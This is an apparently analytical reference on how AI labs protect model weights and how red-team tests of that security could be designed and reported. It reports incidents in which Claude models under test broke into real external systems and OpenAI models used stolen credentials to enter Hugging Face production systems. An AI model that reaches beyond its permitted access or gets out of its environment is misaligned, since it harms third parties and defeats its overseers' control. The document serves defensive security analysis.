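A company can encrypt weights on a disk, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them in memory to run the model. An intruder or administrator with full control of the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent the rest of the machine from reading that memory. The chip can also prove which software it is running, so the company's key server releases the decryption key only to approved software.

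This defends against attackers whom guards and confidentiality agreements do little to stop, such as a data center's own administrators. It doesn't protect against flaws in the approved software or the chip, and researchers have broken several designs of this kind. It also doesn't protect against whoever decides which software is approved.

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security. A tamper-resistant module for storing weights came eighth. These rankings show where experts want more work and are not evidence that any lab's installation works. A company could buy suitable chips, announce the purchase and still release the key to almost any program. An outside tester with full administrator rights on the machine should therefore try to read the weights, and an auditor should examine the rules for releasing the key.

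### Written security thresholds

Several developers have published policies that set how much security a model will need once it reaches a certain level of danger. Such a threshold is useful only if it can force the company to do something it would rather not do. GovAI explains that under Anthropic's old policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The exact wording of the requirement therefore had commercial consequences.

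Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 on May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced that ASL-3 protections were in place for a new model, Claude Opus 4. It described the change as minor and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog:

- The weapons risk it had in mind involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft.
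- Relatively few employees might be able to steal the model, so they don't change the risk much.
- The other risk that calls for ASL-3 involves AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which generally doesn't require stolen weights.

The second reason is the weakest. Having few possible thieves makes theft less likely, but one employee who put the weights online would permanently give everyone the unguarded model, whereas Anthropic can fix its safeguards when someone finds a way around them. In Anthropic's favor, an insider might be more likely to sell the weights secretly than to publish them. The company also disclosed the change, and it hadn't yet determined that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

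The timing still makes the threshold less credible. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it narrowed the standard because it had thought harder about the risk or because it couldn't meet the old one. Either way, a customer who saw only the label "ASL-3" wouldn't have known that it now covered fewer attackers.

#### Who counts as an insider?

The new wording also led to a dispute over people outside the company. Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies and had made no exception for those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centers run its models. An executive at one of them could let spies reach the machines. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year.

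Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the policy didn't cover the threat Habryka described. Karnofsky read "insider" to include people with authorized access at partner companies. Habryka thought this reading could put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights.

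Karnofsky also acknowledged that he had been thinking of people authorized to access the weights themselves, while the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights." He had asked around and still wasn't sure why the policy used that wording. If informed readers can disagree this much about whom a threshold covers, an auditor can't determine whether the company meets it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer version.

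#### Thresholds that are easy to meet

Some thresholds are clear but measure the wrong thing. In its policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to do security or related work, and it reported 5.2 percent. That figure shows that the company spends substantial money on security, but not which attackers the staff can stop.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the reviewers' access and what their reviews contain. Outside review could make a written threshold harder to bend, especially if the reviewers also examine changes to the threshold. The company would also have less reason to adjust a standard to fit a finished model if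 a weaker standard could apply only to models it hadn't yet started to train.

### Isolation that nobody checked

Anthropic has said it may eventually have to keep its weights on an isolated network. Its tests in 2026 show how a company can believe a system is isolated when it isn't.

The tests measured how well Claude models could attack computer systems in a practice environment that was supposed to be closed. The models were told they had no internet access, but the machines were online, and in a few runs the models got into real outside systems. Anthropic said in its July 30 disclosure that neither it nor its testing partner had known about the connection. Moyo (2026), in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, identifies the partner as Irregular, the security auditor where Gekker and two co-authors work. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*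 (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic found the problem only when it went back through its own records after OpenAI disclosed a similar one. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs. Its search missed some records, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

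A simple check would have taken much less work. Before each run, a program on the test machine could have tried to reach an outside address and stopped the test if it connected. Such a check can miss an unusual route, but these machines had live internet access. Harm was rare compared with the number of runs, so a long record without incidents would have been poor evidence that the environment was closed.

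The isolation in these incidents was a sound measure that someone set up incorrectly and nobody verified. It wasn't performative, because Anthropic apparently believed in it. The incidents weren't thefts of weights, and they don't show that the systems holding Anthropic's weights are badly isolated. TechSpot reports that Anthropic called them a "failure of operational security." *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company has since added real-time monitoring and strengthened its test environments. If Anthropic now tells outsiders that an environment is isolated, they can reasonably ask who last tried to get out of it and when.

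### The labs' replies

Labs answer this criticism in two main ways. One is that they can't reveal more without helping attackers. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had weighed transparency against the need to protect sensitive details, and Clinton declined to discuss cloud partners. Habryka, though skeptical, accepted that verifiable information can also help attackers.

The need for secrecy can justify withholding the location of a weak point or the exact rule that triggers an alarm, but it is a poor reason to withhold whether anyone independent has tested a measure, what kind of attacker the tester imitated, and whether the company fixed what the tester found. The TSA's failure rates are classified, but the inspector general and some members of Congress can see them. A lab can similarly show its results to a trusted outsider who publishes only a general verdict.

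Another defense of basic measures is that they stop most attackers. Karnofsky argued that the main danger from ASL-3 models came from individuals and small groups of terrorists, so the situation called for security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers. That is a reasonable standard if the company states it openly. It also explains why certificates, badges and hardware keys are worth having even though a state could get past them.

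But a measure can stop most attackers and still prevent few thefts. Suppose 990 weak attackers each have a 0.01 percent chance of stealing the weights, and ten strong ones each have a 10 percent chance. A measure that stops all the weak attackers and none of the strong ones stops 99 percent of attackers but reduces the expected number of thefts by only 9 percent.

Karnofsky could answer that theft by a state matters less, because a state that wants terrible weapons can develop them without a stolen model. That may be true for some weapons, but a state could also use the model for other purposes or lose its copy to someone else. Karnofsky also said that the threat Habryka described could matter more for more capable models, so his answer needs rechecking with each new generation.

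The table assesses each measure overall. The ratings in the last column are this reference's own judgment, not taken from the sources. They reflect how easily a company could keep a measure for appearance without anyone noticing that it had stopped working, or had never worked against the attacker in question.

| Measure | Can stop | Leaves | Public evidence | Risk of becoming performative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
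| **Compliance certificates** | Attackers who exploit ordinary neglect | Capable groups that target the company | Audits that controls exist and operate | High if offered as proof against states |
| **Phishing training** | A few careless clicks | Anyone who can write to many employees | A large trial with a small effect | High |
| **Guards and badges** | Thieves and intruders at the office | Remote attackers, data center staff | Company descriptions | Moderate |
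| **Staff vetting** | Applicants with a bad record | Recruits who turn later, unknown agents | Almost none for AI labs | Moderate |
| **Confidentiality rules** | Staff who fear a lawsuit | Spies and people who plan to leave | Almost none | High if offered as protection against theft |
| **Two-person approval** | One stolen account, one dishonest employee | Colluding staff, flaws in the software underneath | Company descriptions, no refusal rates | Low if the company tests the approvers |
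| **Limits on outbound data** | Any thief who must copy over the network | Exempt connections, stolen disks, people who can change the limit | Arithmetic, but no published rates | Low once the company publishes a copying time |
| **Hardware-protected computing** | Data center administrators, intruders who control the machine | Flaws in the chip or the approved software | Expert rankings, no test results | Moderate while outsiders can't check the setup |
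| **Written thresholds** | Nobody directly, but they can force other measures | Whoever the company excludes | Published policies and their changes | High if the company can narrow them just before they apply |
| **Isolated environments** | Remote attackers, and models that try to get out | Insiders, and anyone who finds a forgotten connection | Four incidents in which nobody had checked | Moderate, and low with regular checks |

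## What kind of test would show whether an AI lab's security works?

When an AI company says it has "red-teamed" a model, it usually means people tried to get the model to say or do something it shouldn't. Such tests can be useful, but they don't show whether a thief could copy the model's weights.

The US military first used the term "red team" for members of its own forces who played the enemy in war games. Computer security specialists then borrowed it for teams that try to break into an organization's systems. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe how AI companies increasingly use "red-teaming" to mean provoking a model into hateful, false or otherwise unwanted answers. They point out that companies present this work as proof of responsibility and that regulators have relied on it, although the public knows very little about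 how it is done.

A single exercise can confuse the two meanings. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an October 2024 event run by the organization Humane Intelligence and an unnamed US government partner. One stated aim was to assess each model provider's "AI security posture," but the testers' first task was to make the models produce unwanted outputs through an interface built for the purpose. A provider could pass that test while keeping its model weights on a badly protected server.

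### What AI red teams were doing

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviews public accounts of six red-teaming exercises, on models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and surveys 104 research papers. The exercises had little in common. Some companies ran one round of tests, while others ran several and used the early results to decide what to examine next. Some exercises tested for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, but more tested for "harmful" behavior in general.

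The testers were hand-picked experts, crowdworkers, visitors to a hacker conference, or other language models. Crowdworkers and conference visitors typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release. Some testers with little time repeated one kind of attack because it worked easily, and left harder kinds untried. As with the airport tests, the choice of testers and methods affected the results.

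All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. A developer may be able to fix a problem before release, so this isn't damning in itself, but the public accounts often left out what the developer had fixed. Only half gave specific examples of bad behavior, and none gave the full cost of the exercise.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk comes close to security theater. If nobody has defined what a red team must do, a company can truthfully say it used one without saying what the team tried, found or changed. The researchers acknowledge that companies may do more in private. They also report that every exercise found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so the tests themselves weren't theater. The problem is using them to reassure people about dangers that nobody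 tested.

Two critiques from 2025 are more relevant to the theft of model weights. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on red teams in computer security. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system for weak points or exploiting an ordinary software flaw, and none of the security papers reported attacking an AI component. Real attackers use whichever way in is easiest, whether through the AI or through ordinary software.

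Academics can test a chatbot from their desks, but few companies would let them attack the internal network, so companies may test their networks more than published papers suggest. Three people worked on both the critique and the 2024 survey, so the two are not fully independent.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teams should question the whole system, including the people and the organization around a model. It also argues that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the company has a process for recording and ranking the findings, fixing the problems, and checking that the fixes cause no new ones.

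One company's repair also does little to protect other companies unless they learn from it. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a flaw that let people extract training data from a model. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

### Proposals for testing the company itself

In 2026, Gekker and colleagues called for detailed specifications for top-tier red teams that would try to steal an AI company's weights and research secrets or sabotage its work. They warn that existing exercises can give a false sense of security, because organizations often give the team too few resources, restrict what it may attack, or have no way to enforce repairs. A team with too few resources finds fewer weaknesses, and its results leave out any in systems it wasn't allowed to attack. If repairs aren't enforced, a company can announce that it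 was tested while the weaknesses remain. The paper gives no figures for how common these problems are.

The proposed specifications would state the person-years of expert work and the budget an exercise needs. They would allow aggressive methods, such as deceiving employees, planting malicious software and trying to get into buildings. They would also set repair deadlines, for example two weeks for an urgent fault and four for a serious one, and require a new test to confirm each repair.

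Three of the paper's authors work at Irregular, a firm that sells red-teaming and audits, and two of them are co-founders and part-owners. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether these interests had influenced the method or the conclusions.

The paper ranks red-team specifications second among its most cost-effective priorities, but the ranking is weak evidence. Fourteen workshop participants could rate each project's importance from 1 to 5, seven other experts estimated the effort, and two researchers counted existing projects with the same aim. The score was:

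cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted each 5 to 100, each 4 to 10, each 3 to 1, each 2 to 0 and each 1 to −10. Enthusiasm from a few people can therefore outweigh broad agreement. For example, two 5s and eight 3s average 20.8 on this scale, while ten 4s average 10.

The score also depends heavily on the count of existing projects. If the researchers found none and overlooked one, the correct score would be half the published one. The paper acknowledges that confidential work is easy to overlook, and companies rarely publicize attacks on their own networks. Red-team specifications also scored only 18 for importance, while every project in the top ten scored above 35. The best argument for red-team specifications is the one about false security, which doesn't depend on the ranking.

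#### Government testers

Gekker and colleagues also suggest that governments could test AI labs better than private firms can, because a government team can draw on intelligence about how real attackers work. They think continuous or nearly continuous testing may be more valuable than occasional exercises. As a model for assessment, they cite US nuclear plants, where at least two government inspectors work full-time at each operating site.

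Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, offer a more detailed plan. They cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on US infrastructure and military networks. The team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment, and still showed that the defenses were inadequate. Banerjee and Aarne say the findings led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command.

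Under the plan, one or two AI companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the government could require tests of any leading developer that it designated as critical infrastructure or that held federal contracts above a certain value. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into the company's systems. Private specialists would separately try to corrupt a model, starting with different levels of access.

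The plan is about tampering with models rather than stealing them, but the break-in would be much the same either way. A theft exercise would replace the tampering with an attempt to get the weights out.

Companies may hesitate to let an intelligence agency look for holes in their networks, since the agency might keep some of its discoveries for its own use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favors private auditors under public supervision, partly because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough AI experts. These auditors would examine the whole company, including its information security, and state how much confidence the audit justifies. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but according to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible.

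#### No published results

No leading lab appears to have published results from an exercise in which testers tried to steal its weights, though labs may run such exercises privately. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, public reporting on outside assessments of AI was sparse and inconsistent, and that companies sometimes didn't name the assessors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no known thefts of model weights that were confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. Outsiders therefore can't estimate any lab's failure rate from real thefts, and they don't have even a leaked rate like the TSA's.

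### Seven requirements from the airports

The TSA's experience suggests seven requirements for a useful test of an AI lab.

| Requirement | Reason from the airports | At an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside testers** | Screeners scored better when local staff tested them | Testers who don't answer to the people they test |
| **Little notice** | Officers recognized testers or could tell that a test was under way | Only a few senior people know the dates |
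| **Attack routes drawn from threat assessments** | One test scenario in 30 used a PreCheck lane, although the TSA had listed 20 possible attacks through those lanes | Routes based on intelligence and known break-ins |
| **The whole system in scope** | A perfect checkpoint doesn't stop an attacker with a worker's badge | Suppliers, cloud providers and staff, as well as the lab's own network |
| **Rules fixed beforehand** | Leaving out equipment failures can make a bad result look much better | A written definition of success, and of which attempts won't count |
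| **Repair deadlines** | Eight known faults stayed open for 13 to 39 months | A date and a responsible person for every fault |
| **Results that reach those who must act** | A 2025 restriction left TSA leaders off the list of people allowed to see a key finding | Full results for the board and the head of security |

For a security test to be independent, the person who chooses the testers should not be responsible for the result. According to Zenko, the TSA responded to criticism of its local tests by promising airport directors more freedom to use testers from outside the government. Officers would be less likely to recognize these testers, but the director who chose them would still be responsible for the checkpoint's score.

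A similar problem could arise if private firms test the labs. There are only a few leading labs, so a firm that specializes in testing them can't easily afford to lose one as a customer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and the companies they audit. They cite Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

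Surprise also has a drawback, because defenders learn more when they work with the attackers. In purple teaming, attackers and defenders go through an attack together and fix weaknesses as they find them. Gekker and colleagues say this produces richer findings than working separately. A lab could do this after a surprise test, but the joint exercise shouldn't count toward the score.

Sinha and colleagues recommend agreeing on rules of engagement before an exercise. These rules set the exercise's scope, the attackers it imitates, the actions it forbids and how the team will report its findings. They also give legal protection to testers who act in good faith. For a theft exercise, the rules should specify whether the team succeeds by reaching the weights or only by copying them out. Otherwise the company can later choose the definition that makes its security look better.

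### How many failed break-ins are enough?

Suppose testers make ten independent attempts to steal a dummy file of weights, and all ten fail. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the lab is hard to rob. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 26 percent. The ten failures therefore rule out success rates above about 26 percent at 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 26 percent, a thief who made three independent attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

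| Attempts, all of them failures | The true break-in rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 30 | 10 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

For 30 attempts or more, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

Realistic attempts are too expensive to repeat this often. Banerjee and Aarne describe a standard operation by a leading state hacking group as about 100 people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million. Fifty-nine tests on that scale could cost $590 million. The most capable states can put 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion into a single top-priority operation, so no lab will ever run many tests on that scale.

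Attempts by one team are also unlikely to be independent, since the testers share methods and blind spots. The correction used earlier for tests at the same airport gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the correlation between attempts, *ρ*, is 0.3, ten attempts provide only as much information as about 2.7 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 26 to about 67 percent. Two or three teams that don't share their plans would therefore provide better evidence than one team making the same number of attempts.

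AI agents could make test attacks much cheaper, but they might not add many new ideas for attacks. Gekker and colleagues, writing about agents that check each other's work, warn that agents trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes. If copies of one model make a thousand attacks and all of them fail, they may have only tested the same few ideas many times.

Testing the stages of a theft separately gets more information from the same effort. The numbers here are invented:

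1. Testers try ten times to take over an employee's account, and succeed eight times.
2. The company gives them an account, and they reach the machines holding the weights in three of ten attempts.
3. The company lets them start on those machines, and they copy out the dummy file in one of ten attempts.

Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated 2.4 percent chance that the whole theft succeeds (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1). If that is right, ten complete attempts would all fail about 78 percent of the time, so they would probably have revealed no weakness. The separate tests also show the company that its employees' accounts are easy to steal and that it depends heavily on the last two stages.

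The estimate is rough because each rate comes from only ten attempts. It also assumes that success at one stage doesn't change the odds at the next, but a thief who has taken over an administrator's account may find all the later stages easy.

No amount of testing can cover every possible attack. Spelda and Stritecky draw on an argument from the philosophy of software that the number of paths through even a simple program grows too fast for anyone to test them all. Any claim about the program's reliability is therefore a prediction from a sample of paths. The same limit applies to a lab's security, because a lab runs many programs, changes them constantly and employs people who make mistakes.

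A successful theft is easier to interpret, because a single one proves that a way in exists. But once the company closes that way in, the old break-in rate no longer describes its security, so the company has to test again.

### Three objections

#### Results help attackers

A report that explains how testers got in would help a real thief, at least until the lab has fixed the weakness they used. Reporting only that the testers succeeded could also do harm. If several labs have similar models and only one reports that testers got its dummy weights out, thieves will know which lab to try first.

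Two of the 2026 proposals deal with this by limiting who sees the full results. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of government exercises and share anonymized lessons with all the participating companies. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a summary or a redacted version, while their boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report.

A company could also delay publishing until it has fixed the worst faults. The delay needs a limit, such as six months, or the company could postpone bad news forever. Before the test, the company should also commit to publishing the result, whatever it is. If labs publish only when they do well, the public record will contain only good results, however poor their security is.

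#### Testers are weaker than states

Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial service can fully imitate the most capable states. A lab that keeps out a hired team therefore hasn't shown that it would keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

This limits what a lab can conclude from passing the test, but failing it is still informative. Eligible Receiver was convincing because the attackers were so poorly equipped. If a team with ordinary tools can steal the weights, a state surely can.

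Giving testers a head start makes up for some of the difference. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving them an insider's login, knowledge of the company's systems, physical access to its buildings, or the network access that a previously unknown software flaw would provide. A state might spend years and millions of dollars to get that far. Banerjee and Aarne propose starting their tampering exercises with the most access and reducing it in later rounds, to find out how much protection the defenders need to detect and stop the attack.

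Nobody knows how closely a hired team with a head start resembles a real intelligence service. For example, the team may lack the patience to wait for an employee to run into debt, and it can't legally threaten someone's family, so its results are best read as a lower limit on what a state could do.

#### Exercises disrupt work

A test attack on a live training run could ruin a model that cost millions of dollars to train. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore run tampering exercises on separate machines with copies of the real setup, although they aren't sure this is realistic enough. Theft is easier to test, because a dummy file can sit behind the same defenses as the real weights, and copying it doesn't damage them.

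Testers can still do harm by accident. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI models being tested had used stolen credentials to enter part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test's rules should list the systems that are off limits, and someone should be able to stop the test at any hour.

The testers are also a security risk, because they may hold an insider's login and their report shows how to steal from the company. A lab should cancel their access when the exercise ends and protect the report about as well as it protects the weights. These risks are a reason to run a few careful exercises instead of many casual ones, but they are small compared with losing a model that the company can never get back.

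### What a lab could safely publish

Feffer and colleagues propose that any red-team report should state at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the company did about the findings, and what other tests it ran. For a theft exercise, a short public summary could cover:

- who ran and paid for it, and what other business the testers do with the company
- which class of attacker they imitated, and what access they had at the start
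- how many person-years they spent, and which parts of the company were off limits
- how many attempts they made, how many succeeded, and how many the company excluded and why
- how many serious faults they found, and how many of those the company has repaired, had retested or left past the deadline

The summary should leave out the routes the testers took, the names of anyone they fooled, and any flaw that hasn't been fixed. The results for each stage and the time the company took to notice the testers should also stay in the confidential report, because a thief could use them to learn where the defenses are weakest and how long he would have before being noticed.

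An invented example shows how little space this needs:

> An outside firm that does no other work for us spent six person-years trying to copy a dummy weight file. It imitated a well-funded criminal group and could target any of our offices, data centers and suppliers. It made ten attempts, five of which began with an ordinary employee's login. One attempt succeeded, and we excluded none from the count. The testers found seven serious faults. We have repaired six, and the testers have confirmed five of those repairs. The repair of the seventh is overdue.

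A customer could learn more from this than from a certificate. One success in ten means that the break-in rate at the time could have been as high as 39 percent for that kind of attacker, again assuming independent attempts. The customer could also ask specifically about the overdue repair. A thief would learn that one serious fault remains, but not where it is.

The summary also needs a date and a list of changes that would make it obsolete, such as a new data center or cloud provider. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. A lab that adds computing capacity every few months would then have to keep testing or stop citing the old result.
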